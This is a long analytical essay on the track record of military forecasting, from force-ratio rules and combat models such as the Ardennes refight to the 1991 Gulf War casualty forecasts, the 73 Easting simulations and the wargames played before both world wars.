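Smaller databases show that an attack's chance of success at given odds depends heavily on who is fighting. In articles on the rule for the Dupuy Institute, Lawrence counted 116 division-sized engagements in Western Europe in 1944. All 42 attacks at odds of 2.7 to one or better succeeded, as did 79% of those at between 1.15 and 1.9 to one. On the Eastern Front in 1943, German attacks on Soviet troops failed only 6% of the time at odds of roughly 1.2 to 1.9 to one, while Soviet attacks on German troops failed 44% of the time at between 1.9 and 2.9 to one. None of these figures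 supports the Army manual's claim.

Extra troops matter more than the record of past battles suggests, because commanders choose when to attack. An outnumbered commander who attacks usually has some other advantage, such as surprise or better soldiers, so attacks at poor odds look safer than they would be for an ordinary army. The American Civil War reduces this problem because the two armies had similar weapons, training and officers. In that war, outnumbered attackers won only 2 of 14 battles, attackers with up to twice the defender's numbers won about 8 of 26, and attackers with slightly more than twice won 3 of 6. Numbers seem to matter more when the armies are alike, though these samples are small.

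In the 1980s the three-to-one rule became part of an argument over whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. The political scientist John Mearsheimer thought it could, partly because Soviet forces would struggle to get a three-to-one advantage where they needed to break through. Joshua Epstein, who had built a rival model in which the defender can give up ground to reduce losses, replied that attackers had often won at much lower force ratios. In a 1989 exchange in the journal *International Security*, Mearsheimer answered that Epstein was testing the wrong rule. He said the real one concerned combat power at the point of attack, so it could not be refuted by troop counts or by the balance across a whole theater. Dupuy joined the exchange, arguing that raw force ratios mean little unless they are adjusted for terrain, posture, surprise and troop quality.

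Epstein was right about the rule in its usual form, since the battle records contradict it. Mearsheimer's version makes more military sense. In the invented battle for the hills, Red's position nearly doubles its strength, so Blue needs about two to one to be even and more than that to break through quickly. But this version is much harder to test, because few records give the strength of both sides at the exact point of attack, and somebody who already knows the result has to choose the multipliers that turn troops into combat power.

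### A large official model refights the Ardennes

Armies rarely test their big campaign models against real campaigns. In an early attempt in the 1960s, analysts at NATO's military headquarters ran a model called ATLAS on the German invasion of Western Europe in May 1940. According to Dupuy, the model had the Allies advancing to the Rhine. That was reasonable given that they had more troops and better tanks, but France actually fell in six weeks. When the analysts adjusted the model and reran it, the Allies reached Berlin, and the analysts decided that 1940 was too long ago to be a useful test.

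The Concepts Analysis Agency made a more serious attempt when it tested its Concepts Evaluation Model using the Ardennes records described earlier. The agency used the model to assess what American forces could do and would need in a large war, including ammunition. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Let's talk about artillery shells*, the Army wanted to know how many shells a war with the Soviet Union would take.

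Walter Bauman, an analyst at the agency, described the test in the journal of the Military Operations Research Society. He ran a version of the model with random variation 16 times. Each run started with the real positions, strengths and weapons of December 16, 1944, when 12 German divisions and other units attacked six American divisions. Reinforcements arrived on their real dates and went to the sectors where they had fought. Otherwise, the model's rules determined who attacked, who retreated and what they lost over the next 32 days. Bauman did not adjust the inputs to make the results match the real battle.

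After eight days, near the peak of the German advance, the model's average front line had the bulge in about the right place, with a spike pointing toward the Belgian city of Namur. Farther south, the model showed almost no German progress, although the real advance had averaged 13 km. It also made the Allied counterattack much too fast. Bauman attributes this to the program moving units efficiently and exploiting every success, while real commanders were cautious and their troops had to rest.

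The model overestimated total American and British casualties by about 12%, which is impressive for a month-long campaign. It overestimated German casualties by about 44% and put German tank losses at almost double the real figure. The breakdown of Allied casualties was less accurate than the total. The share killed or wounded was nearly twice the real share, and the share captured or missing was only about a third of the real share.

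The model's strangest result was that the Allies lost almost no artillery, when they actually lost 195 pieces, most of them in the first 12 days. The Germans broke through so quickly that they overran the guns, and the model had no way to represent a breakthrough. This limitation matters beyond the artillery count, because a breakthrough is what a general most wants to predict. The model came close to the tonnage of ammunition that the Allies fired but greatly overestimated the German figure.

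Lawrence, in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases*, calls this one of the few actual validations done outside his own institute. In the Dupuy Institute's *Battles versus Campaigns (for Validation)*, however, he objects that Bauman compared only results for the campaign as a whole. The database covers more than 2,000 days of fighting by individual divisions, but nobody compared these with the model. Nobody separately tested the two smaller programs that supply the model's loss rates, either. This gap is serious because losses that are too high in one sector can cancel losses that are too low in another, making the total look accurate.

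The test was also easier than a forecast. In early December 1944 the Allies did not expect a major attack in the Ardennes, let alone know which divisions would reinforce which sector on which day. An analyst who had to guess all this would probably have done worse.

### Predicting the winners of whole wars

For whole wars, scholars often compare the countries' resources instead of modeling battles. Their standard measure is the capability ratio. To calculate it, they first average each country's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, soldiers and military spending. This average is the country's power index. The capability ratio is one country's index divided by the sum of the two countries' indexes. For example, if Northland's index is 0.06 and Southland's is 0.02, Northland's capability ratio is 0.75.

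In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the capability ratio predicted the outcomes of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars, barely better than random guessing. They then used a combination of machine-learning methods to estimate, from the same underlying data, how much each component mattered and under what conditions. The resulting score, which gives a probability for each possible outcome, was an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio at predicting outcomes.

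The national statistics therefore contained useful information that was lost in the simple average. But a tenfold improvement on a very weak predictor is modest. If the capability ratio removed 1% of the error left by guessing, for example, a predictor ten times better would still leave 90% of it. Most militarized disputes also end without a clear winner and never become wars, so a score that predicts stalemates well may be less useful for predicting who would win a war.

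Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) found that standard measures of national strength picked the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. Biddle argues that such counts do so badly because force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons, matters most. Since about 1918, modern firepower has destroyed any large force that moves in the open. Armies survive it by using what Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover, and advance in small groups while other troops fire at the enemy to stop them shooting back. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth, and hold back reserves to block a breakthrough.

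Biddle tested this on battles in which a prediction based on numbers and technology would have been wrong. In March 1918 the Germans had only a small advantage in numbers on the Western Front as a whole, and trench warfare had favored the defender for more than three years. Yet they advanced up to 40 miles by using the new methods against a British defense that had too many troops near the front. In July 1944, at Operation Goodwood in Normandy, the British had far more tanks than the Germans and the support of heavy bombers. But they sent their tanks forward in dense masses with too little infantry against a German defense several miles deep, and they lost hundreds of tanks without breaking through. In computer simulations of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War, Biddle and colleagues found that American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis prepared their positions properly.

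The cases are good evidence that the same numbers can lead to very different results, but they don't show that numbers are unimportant. Biddle himself expects numbers to matter more when both armies have mastered the modern system, and the Civil War figures suggest something similar for armies that fight alike. Three battles are also too few to establish how much weight a forecast should give to force employment.

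One clear advantage of the theory over Dupuy's CEV is that forecasters can look for the habits it describes, such as digging in properly or keeping a reserve, in exercises and recent fighting before a war begins. But Biddle judged the armies on these habits long after their battles, when the winners were known. A fairer test would be to have observers rate two armies in peacetime, record the ratings, and compare them with the result if the armies ever fought.

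## Campaign analysis and the 1991 Gulf War forecasts

A real forecast has to be made before the war, when nobody can judge how good an army is from its results. To forecast a particular operation, scholars often use campaign analysis, the short and open kind of calculation that Curry made about Soviet supply trucks. The 1991 Gulf War was a rare public test of the method. Several analysts published forecasts of the ground war before it began. Some used a campaign analysis or a computer model, and one used no model.

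### How a campaign analysis works

Tecott and Halterman (2021), in *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, divide campaign analysis into six steps. Suppose Northland is considering attacking Southland's border defenses. The analyst first chooses a question, such as how many casualties Northland would suffer in breaking through. The analyst then sets a scenario, in which 100,000 Northland troops attack head-on and Southland's army stands and fights. The third step is to build a model, which here multiplies the number of troops by a daily casualty rate and by the number of days.

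The analyst then assigns values. Past battles might suggest a casualty rate of 0.2% to 1% a day, with a best guess of 0.5%, and a duration of 5 to 20 days, with a best guess of 10. The best guesses give 5,000 casualties. In the fifth step, sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies these values to see how much the estimate changes. Changing only the rate gives 2,000 to 10,000 casualties, and changing both the rate and the duration gives 1,000 to 20,000. Finally, the analyst interprets and presents the results.

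The widest range is a little misleading, because the result would reach either end only if the guesses for rate and duration were both badly off in the same direction. *The Case For Campaign Analysis* recommends an "input distribution approach," in which the analyst gives each input a spread of likely values and runs the whole spread through the model. If all the rates and durations in Northland's ranges are equally likely, and the two are independent, 90% of the results fall between about 2,300 and 15,300 casualties.

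That range covers only uncertainty about the rate and the duration. It doesn't allow for Southland's army surrendering on the first morning, or for Northland going around the defenses, because the scenario ruled out both.

Tecott and Halterman tried their approach on two published studies, one of NATO's prospects against the Warsaw Pact and one of whether China's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. They could show how uncertain the studies' answers were, but not whether those answers were right, because neither war has happened. Barry Posen, the political scientist who wrote the NATO study, also made a forecast for the 1991 Gulf War.

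### The forecasts

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States assembled a coalition to drive it out. Mearsheimer, Epstein and Dupuy, who had argued about the three-to-one rule in the 1980s, published forecasts of the war. The Pentagon published none, but several of its figures leaked. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* collects most of them.

Posen applied Allied casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israeli rates from 1967 and 1973 to a frontal attack. Epstein used his Adaptive Dynamic Model, in which a defender can give up ground to reduce losses. Dupuy combined the TNDM with historical casualty data. Mearsheimer compared the two armies and used his judgment.

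| Forecast | Date | Method | Days of ground war | US killed | US killed and wounded | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council (leaked) | Sept. 1990 | Reportedly computer models | – | – | 20,000–30,000 | Casualties 33–49 |
| Posen | Nov. 1990 | Campaign analysis | About 20 | 1,000 in the better case | 4,000–10,000 | Killed 7, casualties 7–16 |
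| Epstein | Dec. 1990 | Adaptive Dynamic Model | 15–21 | 1,049–4,136 | 3,344–16,059 | Killed 7–28, casualties 5–26 |
| Central Command medical staff (leaked) | Dec. 1990 | Unknown | – | 7,000 | 20,000 | Killed 47, casualties 33 |
| Dupuy, preferred plan | Dec. 1990–Jan. 1991 | TNDM and historical data | 10–14 | 1,154 | 5,759 | Killed 8, casualties 9 |
| Mearsheimer | Jan. 1991 | Judgment | 7 or fewer | Under 1,000 | – | Killed under 7 |
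| US Army planners | Feb. 1991 | Official planning figures | – | – | 20,000 in the first five days | Casualties 33 |
| **Actual** | | | **4** | **148** | **615** | |

The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* cites the Congressional Research Service for the actual figures. These figures exclude 235 Americans who died from accidents and other non-combat causes.

All of these forecasters expected the coalition to win. The Pentagon's modelers apparently did too, since Stars and Stripes (1990) reported in late December that computer models of ground warfare supported the administration's promise of an overwhelming victory. The casualty forecasts were much less accurate, and every one that missed was too high.

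Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967 provides a simple baseline for judging the forecasts. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, calculates that the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate. Applying Israel's rate to the 540,000 Americans in the Gulf would have given a forecast of at least 1,600 deaths, about 11 times too many. Mearsheimer's and Dupuy's forecasts and Posen's better case were all more accurate than this baseline, while Epstein's range included that figure. The forecast by Central Command's medical staff was far less accurate than the baseline.

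The press gave Mearsheimer most of the credit after the war, but his ceiling of 1,000 deaths was the same as Posen's better case. His advantage was in forecasting a ground war of a week or less. He repeated that forecast three weeks into the bombing in *Liberation in Less Than a Week* (Mearsheimer, 1991). The article argued that Iraqi troops could fight from fortified positions but not in mobile tank battles, as a recent clash at the Saudi town of Khafji had confirmed. American tanks were better, particularly at night, and Iraq effectively had no air force.

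Mearsheimer was wrong about how the battle would go. He expected the Americans to break through a 20-mile stretch of the Saudi-Kuwaiti border, in what would probably be the only large battle, while Iraq's elite Republican Guard stayed out of the fight. The main attack instead went around the Iraqi defenses, through the desert to the west, and the heaviest fighting was against the Guard. Dupuy had recommended a long bombing campaign followed by an armored sweep through the western desert, which is close to what happened, but his casualty figures, unlike Mearsheimer's, were far too high. In this war, judging the quality of the two armies correctly helped a forecaster more than knowing where the attack would come.

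Dupuy's casualty forecast is hard to score because he made several. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* lists his figures for five plans, ranging from bombing alone, with 380 to 630 American casualties, to a frontal assault, with as many as 16,645. The actual total of 615 falls within the range for bombing alone, but is less than half the lowest figure for any plan with a ground attack. The preferred-plan figures in the table come from Dupuy's *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* (1991), written after the war. Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (2020) gives Dupuy's forecast as only 3,337 casualties, which would reduce the overestimate from nine times the actual total to five. Dupuy also forecast that the whole war would last 30 to 42 days, and it lasted about 42. His total was close because he expected a shorter air campaign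 and a longer ground war, and these errors offset each other.

A far more definite forecast, from November 1990, used a statistical model fitted to past wars involving great powers. It predicted that between 100,000 and about a million combatants would die on all sides. Its author said that any total outside this range would prove the forecast wrong, and the real total was almost certainly below it. There is no exact count of the Iraqi dead, but Mueller (1995) estimates in *The Perfect Enemy* that no more than a few thousand Iraqi soldiers died. If the figure was 3,000, even the bottom of the forecast range was about 30 times too high. A US Air Force survey implies that the bombing killed or wounded about 34,000 Iraqi troops, which is still far below 100,000 even with the wounded included.

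Some other published forecasts can't be scored. The Center for Defense Information, a Pentagon watchdog group, forecast 10,000 American deaths in a drive to Baghdad that the coalition never made. Almost three weeks before the ground attack, the wargame designer Mark Herman described the liberation of Kuwait City in *The Last 36 Hours?* (1991), but he labeled all the dates fictional. The defense consultant Edward Luttwak told the Senate that a ground invasion would kill thousands of Americans. He later told The Seattle Times (*Prophets And Losses*) that this wasn't his real forecast, because he had been arguing for relying on air power. "As an advocate," Luttwak said, "you only make forecasts when they are conducive to your advocacy."

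### Wrong inputs or wrong models?

A forecast can fail because a sound model was given the wrong inputs, or because the model would be wrong even with the right ones. Epstein blamed the inputs. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Doomsday for War Forecasts*, that the Iraqis hadn't resisted and that "if the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply."

Some of the inputs were certainly wrong. The Dupuy Institute thinks that the earliest official estimates assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps and a force of Marines. Partly because it feared heavy casualties, the administration approved a second corps and an attack around the flank. The estimates therefore helped to prevent the battle they described, and nobody can say how accurate they would have been. An early Army figure of about 40,000 losses probably came from a plan for a different operation, the defense of Saudi Arabia. But differences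 in the plan don't explain the estimates of 20,000 casualties from December and February, which came after the administration had approved the larger force and the flank attack.

Nobody foresaw 38 days of bombing before the ground attack. Analysts outside the government also didn't know how many Iraqi troops there were. Dupuy assumed 480,000 Iraqis against 435,000 coalition troops, which gave Iraq a slight numerical advantage. The Air Force survey later put the Iraqis at no more than 336,000 in January, and at 200,000 to 220,000 after the bombing and desertions. They faced about 540,000 coalition troops, so the coalition outnumbered them by around 2.6 to one. Mueller explains that many Iraqi soldiers had gone home on leave and never come back. American intelligence missed this partly because Washington had banned reconnaissance flights over Iraq and Kuwait before the war, for fear of starting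 it early.

After the war, Dupuy corrected his assumptions about the bombing, the surprise and the quality of the two armies, and recalculated American casualties in the ground war. His new estimate was 79 killed and 417 wounded, and he put the actual figures at about 95 and 368. The estimate is very close, but Dupuy already knew the actual casualties when he chose the corrections.

Epstein's defense is weaker, because an army's decision to give up is part of a war. If a model has no way to represent surrender, better data about tanks and troops will not fix it. The Pentagon's models had the same gap. Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001) reports that modelers accurately predicted the course of the air campaign, but that most greatly overestimated American casualties on the ground. They could calculate whether a stealth aircraft would evade Iraqi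 radar, but not whether Iraqi soldiers would fight. Epstein could have added a second scenario in which the Iraqi army collapsed, and stated how likely he thought that was. His figures would then have been a forecast of the war, not just of what would happen if the Iraqis fought hard.

The high casualty forecasts caused problems, even though overestimating is the safer mistake when deciding how many hospital beds to send. Anderson argues that the forecasts led Army planners to prioritize medical support over combat power. According to Government Executive, some units advanced too cautiously because they had trained in simulations where every enemy fought to the death. Mueller adds that exaggerated fears of the Iraqi army delayed the ground attack and led to unnecessary bombing.

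### Why so few coalition soldiers died

To improve their forecasts, modelers needed to know why the losses had been so low. The most popular explanation was technology. A Los Angeles Times article (1991) published a few days after the war partly credited five weeks of attack by the world's most advanced arsenal. The Americans had precision weapons, and their tanks had thermal sights that could detect a target's heat through darkness or blowing sand.

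Biddle raises several problems with this explanation. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. The US Marines attacked mainly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training center in California, American units with the best tanks usually lose to a skilled mock enemy that simulates Soviet-made tanks like the Iraqis'.

Mueller argues that the Iraqis barely fought. In his view, they had little strategy, poor leadership and almost no intention of fighting a war, and their morale had largely collapsed before the bombing began. This was easier to see afterward. In January 1991, Mueller himself warned in the *New York Times* that the Iraqis might fight house to house in Kuwait City.

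Mueller's account fits the conscripts at the border, who surrendered in large numbers, better than it fits the Republican Guard. Biddle cites reports of Guard units firing back at close range and counterattacking after dark, and estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks resisted. The whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Yet the American-led corps that overran the Guard had only 47 dead, so casualties were far below what forecasters expected even where the Iraqis fought.

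Biddle explains this by a combination of skill and technology. Modern weapons make mistakes very deadly, the Iraqis made many, and the Americans were skilled enough to exploit them. His main evidence is a tank battle fought in a sandstorm on February 26, near a map line called 73 Easting. Three American cavalry troops, with 68 armored vehicles in all, attacked a Republican Guard brigade. The fighting between the two sides that day destroyed 113 Iraqi armored vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier, and American fire probably hit a second American vehicle by mistake.

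The Army and two defense research organizations then reconstructed the battle almost minute by minute. They surveyed the battlefield, interviewed the American participants and showed them the reconstruction on screen so they could correct it. In *73 Easting*, Orlansky and Thorpe call the result the most detailed record of any battle up to that time. Analysts put the data into Janus, an Army computer model that simulates individual vehicles and weapons, and refought the battle under different conditions.

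Biddle concentrates on two Iraqi mistakes. The Guard had piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which gave away their positions and didn't stop American shells. Its outposts also failed to warn of the attack, so many crews were still outside their vehicles, sheltering from air raids, when it began.

| Iraqi tanks dug in | Iraqis warned | US thermal sights | US control of the air | US vehicles lost in the simulation |
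|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 (real conditions) |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 39 |
| No | No | No | Yes | 16 |
| No | No | No | No | 40 |

When the Iraqis made either mistake, the Americans won with very few losses. When the Iraqis made neither, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, even with thermal sights and control of the air. A tank below ground level can stay hidden until its crew sees a target, so thermal sights can't detect it until the two sides are close together. American skill also mattered, because attackers who arrived strung out instead of in a tight formation lost more than 25 vehicles, even when everything else matched the real battle.

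These results are a problem for any model that gives each weapon a fixed value. Thermal sights cut American losses from 16 to 2 when the Iraqis had no warning, and from 39 to about 2 when they did. Biddle also concludes that better weapons will make the results of future wars vary more widely with the enemy's skill. If so, forecasters will need to give wider ranges unless they find a way to measure skill.

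The simulation is weaker evidence than the battle itself. Its first row simulates a battle whose outcome was already known, and the other rows describe battles that nobody fought. A real American commander would probably have stopped the attack before losing 50 vehicles. The runs also can't settle the argument with Mueller, because Janus's simulated soldiers, whom Government Executive calls "brave but stupid automatons," don't lose heart. The evidence suggests that Mueller is mostly right about the border troops and Biddle about the Guard, so most of the models were wrong about both.

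### The "base of sand"

The poor forecasts strengthened a criticism that two insiders had already made. Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, argued that the Pentagon was coming to depend on combat models without checking whether they were valid. They wrote the paper in March 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait, and updated it in mid-February 1991, before the ground war. It drew on a workshop of scientists and analysts who had all built military models.

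Davis and Blumenthal called the Pentagon's approach "fatally flawed" because officials were spending heavily on connecting models while giving far too little attention to what was in them. Modelers, historians and war planners rarely talked to each other. Modelers had no strong science of war to draw on, and no office was responsible for creating one.

The two proposed an Office of Military Science that would pay for historical research, publish comparisons of rival models and support experiments. They didn't want it to certify models as valid, since a model may suit one study and not another, and central certification would suggest more certainty than anyone had. They thought analysts should use models less to produce answers than to set out what is known and explore the unknowns.

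This is good advice for planning, but it doesn't give a casualty estimate to a decision-maker who needs one. Judging by the Gulf War record, a more modest remedy is to publish the estimate with its scenario, its range and a simple comparison such as Israel's losses in 1967. Some newer work is moving toward more open models. *BEAM* (Gallagher, Comar and Sturgeon, 2024), which cites Tecott and Halterman, presents a campaign simulation that the United States is giving to NATO countries for free, with a detailed description of its algorithms. On validity, the Dupuy Institute wrote 25 years after the war that many of Davis and Blumenthal's concerns had still not been addressed.

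### Later forecasts for Bosnia and Iraq

In a post on predictions that appears with *The Sad Story Of The Captured Iraqi DESERT STORM Documents*, The Dupuy Institute claims to have correctly predicted casualties in the Gulf War, the American peacekeeping mission in Bosnia that began in 1995, and the insurgency in Iraq after 2003. Dupuy's Gulf War forecast did better than the official ones, but it wasn't correct, because real casualties fell below its stated margin of error for every plan with a ground attack.

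Bosnia was an easier test. A senior Army analysis office had told the Joint Staff that no method existed for predicting losses in such an operation, so the institute deserves credit for trying. American losses were very low. However, the only competing predictions the institute knows of were warnings of another Vietnam. Anyone would also have done well by assuming that a peacekeeping force would lose few soldiers once the warring sides had signed an agreement.

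The director of a military analysis organization told the institute that its Iraq estimate was too high, and that the United States would lose fewer than 2,000 killed and withdraw within a couple of years. About 4,500 American service members died, and the troops stayed until the end of 2011. The institute was right to expect heavier losses than the director did, and that was the more important judgment in 2004.

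The institute jokes about how impressive three correct predictions would be. The chance of getting all three right would be about one in eight if each had a 50% chance, and about one in 27 if each had a one-in-three chance. Both figures are guesses, because there is no agreed baseline for what an ordinary expert would have forecast.

The best-documented forecasts for the 2003 invasion of Iraq came from Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. Having seen how the 1991 forecasts turned out, he gave a range instead of a single number. *Counting Casualties* put American deaths at between about 100, with little fighting, and 5,000, with intense fighting in the cities. About 140 Americans had died when President Bush declared major combat over on May 1, 2003, which was within the range. But the top figure was 50 times the bottom one, and O'Hanlon attached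 no probabilities to the two cases. A commander could have learned from the forecast that fighting in the cities mattered most, but not how much of it to expect.

O'Hanlon also considered what would follow the invasion. Brookings Institution's *Overthrowing Saddam* estimated that keeping order in Iraq would cost the United States $5 billion to $20 billion a year for several years, and warned that this might be a greater concern than the cost of winning the war. The warning was right, but the estimate was much too low. At its peak, the war cost more than $100 billion a year.

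## Map games before the two world wars

In a wargame, unlike in the combat models of 1991, a person plays the enemy and can make choices the planners did not expect. Officers played many such games on maps before both world wars, including several about campaigns their countries later fought. Writers on wargaming often say these games predicted what happened, but some of the best-known stories are wrong.

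### How a map game runs

The organizers first write a scenario that sets out who is at war, where each army stands and what its commanders know. A team plays each army, and the teams usually work in separate rooms. In each turn of a British game from 1905, according to Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, the players read an intelligence report on the results of their last orders and wrote new ones, and the umpires then worked out what happened. After the last turn, the director usually discusses the play with everyone.

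Suppose Southland's team orders a division to hold a bridge, while Northland's team orders two divisions to cross it. Only the umpires have a map that shows both armies. They measure the distances and find that Northland's troops will reach the bridge at noon, but tell Northland's players only that their scouts have come under fire from the far bank. If Northland attacks anyway, the umpires compare the two forces and get odds of two to one. Under their table, an attack at these odds might fail on a die roll of 1 or 2, succeed with heavy losses on a 3 or 4, and succeed with light losses on a 5 or 6. They roll a 2, so the attack fails. The umpires then give each team a report of what its own troops could have seen.

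The players supply only the orders, while the organizers supply the scenario and the table, so anyone scoring a game has to separate what the players discovered from what the organizers assumed.

### The British and German games of 1905

In 1905 Major General James Grierson, the British Army's Director of Military Operations, ran a game about sending troops to help Belgium against a German invasion. Serious planning had not begun, and Grierson wanted to introduce the problem. In the scenario, French fortresses had stopped a German attack on France. Several months into the war, Germany sent about seven corps, each with tens of thousands of troops, through Belgium to get around the fortresses. The organizers judged that the British would need at least three weeks to reach Belgium.

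Over nine turns, the Germans pushed the small Belgian army aside and reached the French frontier. Before they could cross it, British and Belgian troops attacked their right flank and took the town of Ciney. The director ruled that the Allies could not have held the town, but that the attack would have thrown Germany's strained supply system into chaos. William Robertson, who commanded the German team, concluded that the Allies had little chance of stopping such an advance unless the British came quickly and in strength.

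The real invasion of Belgium began on August 4, 1914, the day after Germany declared war on France, and involved more than twice as many corps as the game. The British fought their first battle, at Mons, on August 23 and had to retreat the next day. Robertson's conclusion held up well, but the scenario was wrong about when the Germans would invade and underestimated their numbers.

Britain's official wargaming handbook nevertheless credits the game with helping the country to "presciently anticipate the Schlieffen plan," Germany's plan to defeat France by marching through Belgium. Halstead points out that the organizers had written an invasion of Belgium into the scenario. He also finds no direct link between the game and any strategic decision. The game did encourage a false belief that Germany would enter Belgium only after months of war, giving Britain time to prepare. According to the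 historian John Gooch, whom Halstead quotes, this assumption took years to eradicate, although nothing in the play had tested it.

In the same year, Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the German General Staff, played out his planned march through Belgium several times against his best officers. He commanded the German side and sent a strong right wing around the French fortresses and across the Seine west of Paris. After the first round, senior officers prepared four possible French counterattacks and tried three of them. They assessed the results, changed the French plans and played again. Germany won. This was a more thorough test than a single game, but the historian Gerhard Gross argues that Schlieffen deliberately left out the French response he considered most dangerous.

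Schlieffen's idea was for a war against France alone, while Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan. In 1914 his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, used it in a war against both countries. The French and British stopped the Germans at the Marne in September, after Moltke had sent two corps east to face the Russians. Schlieffen had assumed a different war, so the defeat doesn't refute the game.

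Since 1999 historians have argued about whether Schlieffen meant the march as a war plan. Terence Zuber pointed to other German exercises, in which the army waited for its enemies to invade and then counterattacked. Critics reply that these were for training officers. In late 1905 one such exercise put seven-eighths of the army in the east, unlike the war plans drafted that year. Halstead sides with the critics and adds that exercise records survive because they were less secret than the real plans, most of which the staff burned once they were out of date. The surviving records may therefore reveal little about what the army expected to do.

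### The Russian game at Kiev

Russia's General Staff held its game in April 1914, when its war plan was already complete. The plan concentrated on Austria-Hungary, in the region of Galicia, but also sent two armies to invade German East Prussia. Many senior officers wanted to drop that invasion and use the troops against Austria-Hungary. The General Staff had already transferred one of them, General Nikolai Kliuev, to a distant command. It intended the game mainly to convince the others that the plan would work, and the game also gave them practice issuing orders.

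Play began on the tenth day of mobilization. The Germans, who had only five corps in the east, attacked the Russian First Army near the Neman River and nearly defeated it while the Second Army was too far away to help. The Russians drove the Germans back only after three German corps had left for France to meet a newly arrived British force. They then began invading East Prussia. In Galicia, the Russians defeated an Austro-Hungarian drive to the north and were surrounding enemy forces near Lemberg, now Lviv, when the game ended. The directors took the victory as support for their plan and drew few other lessons.

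In August the Russians invaded East Prussia, and the Germans destroyed the Russian Second Army at Tannenberg while the First Army was too far away to help. Kliuev, who by then commanded a corps in the Second Army, was captured. Two corps that Moltke had taken from the west were on their way to East Prussia, and no German corps left for France. The game was more accurate about Galicia, where the Russians took Lemberg in early September and inflicted enormous losses on the Austro-Hungarian army, although most of it escaped.

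Halstead shows that the Kiev game began with a German attack on Russia, so the players never tested the Russian invasion that failed at Tannenberg. Writers on wargaming nevertheless often claim that the game foretold the defeat and that the generals ignored it. The First Army's trouble on the Neman in the game could still have served as a warning that the two armies were too far apart. But anyone who could read a map could see this danger, so the game deserves little credit for revealing it.

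### The US Naval War College and Admiral Nimitz's remark

Between the wars, students at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, regularly played wargames in their courses. The faculty ran the games under rules that included the latest estimates of what each side's ships and aircraft could do. In the early games, students often refought historical battles or fought the British navy. Later games followed War Plan Orange, the Navy's plan for defeating Japan.

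The games helped teach a generation of officers that the fleet would have to capture islands on its way across the Pacific as bases for fuel and repairs. It could not rush to the Philippines and win one great battle, because it would be crossing thousands of miles of ocean, far from any dockyard. American forces captured islands in roughly this way from 1943 to 1945. According to the Hoover Institution article on these games, they pushed the Navy toward the aircraft carriers and amphibious forces it would need. The games influenced the Navy mainly through the officers who had played them, because Navy leaders often dismissed the games themselves.

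Chester Nimitz, who had studied at the college and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, gave the games their most famous endorsement. According to a Hoover Institution article, he said in a 1960 lecture at the college that officers there had fought the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise." The popular version, which appears in Navy Matters' *war games* (2013), adds an exception for "kamikaze tactics toward the end of the war." The historian Craig Symonds includes the same exception when he paraphrases the remark in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*. The Hoover article may have quoted only part of the sentence. Nimitz was speaking 15 years after the war, to students at the college he was praising.

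The remark is too generous, even with its exception for kamikazes. One night in August 1942, Japanese cruisers surprised an Allied force near Savo Island and sank four heavy cruisers. Japan's navy had spent years training for night battles and had an excellent long-range torpedo, and American officers had underestimated both. The Americans' own torpedoes often failed. Submarine torpedoes tended to run too deep, explode early or not explode at all, and the Navy did not fix the last of the main faults until late 1943. The torpedo that American aircraft carried at Midway was so slow and unreliable that it "essentially did not work," according to Isom's *The Battle of Midway* (2000).

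No game could have revealed the faulty torpedoes, because umpires take a torpedo's chance of success from the rules. The Navy needed to fire more live torpedoes to find the fault. It also needed better intelligence about Japanese training and weapons to foresee the danger of fighting at night. Having an opponent in the game should help most in predicting the enemy's choices, but the officers playing Japan did not think of the kamikaze attacks, which began in October 1944.

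Nimitz's phrase "so many different ways" also weakens his claim, because officers who had seen almost every possible event in some game still would not have known which ones to expect. Scoring the games fairly would require knowing how often they got each event wrong.

### The study that predicted Japan's defeat

Japan had a much more definite forecast. In the autumn of 1940 the government founded the Total War Research Institute, a school for promising officials and officers. Ichikawa (2008), in *Early Japanese Gaming Simulation Efforts*, dates its first games to July 1941. The students played the cabinet of "Blue Country," which stood for Japan, and decided how to respond as a world crisis developed. According to the translated *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War*, in August this cabinet chose to delay a peace proposal from A, apparently the United States, and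 promised not to attack D, apparently the Soviet Union, as long as D kept to its treaty with Japan.

By late August the institute had concluded that Japan would lose a war with the United States. According to the journalist Naoki Inose, who later interviewed survivors, the students expected early victories, then a long war that would exhaust Japan, and finally a Soviet attack, all of which happened.

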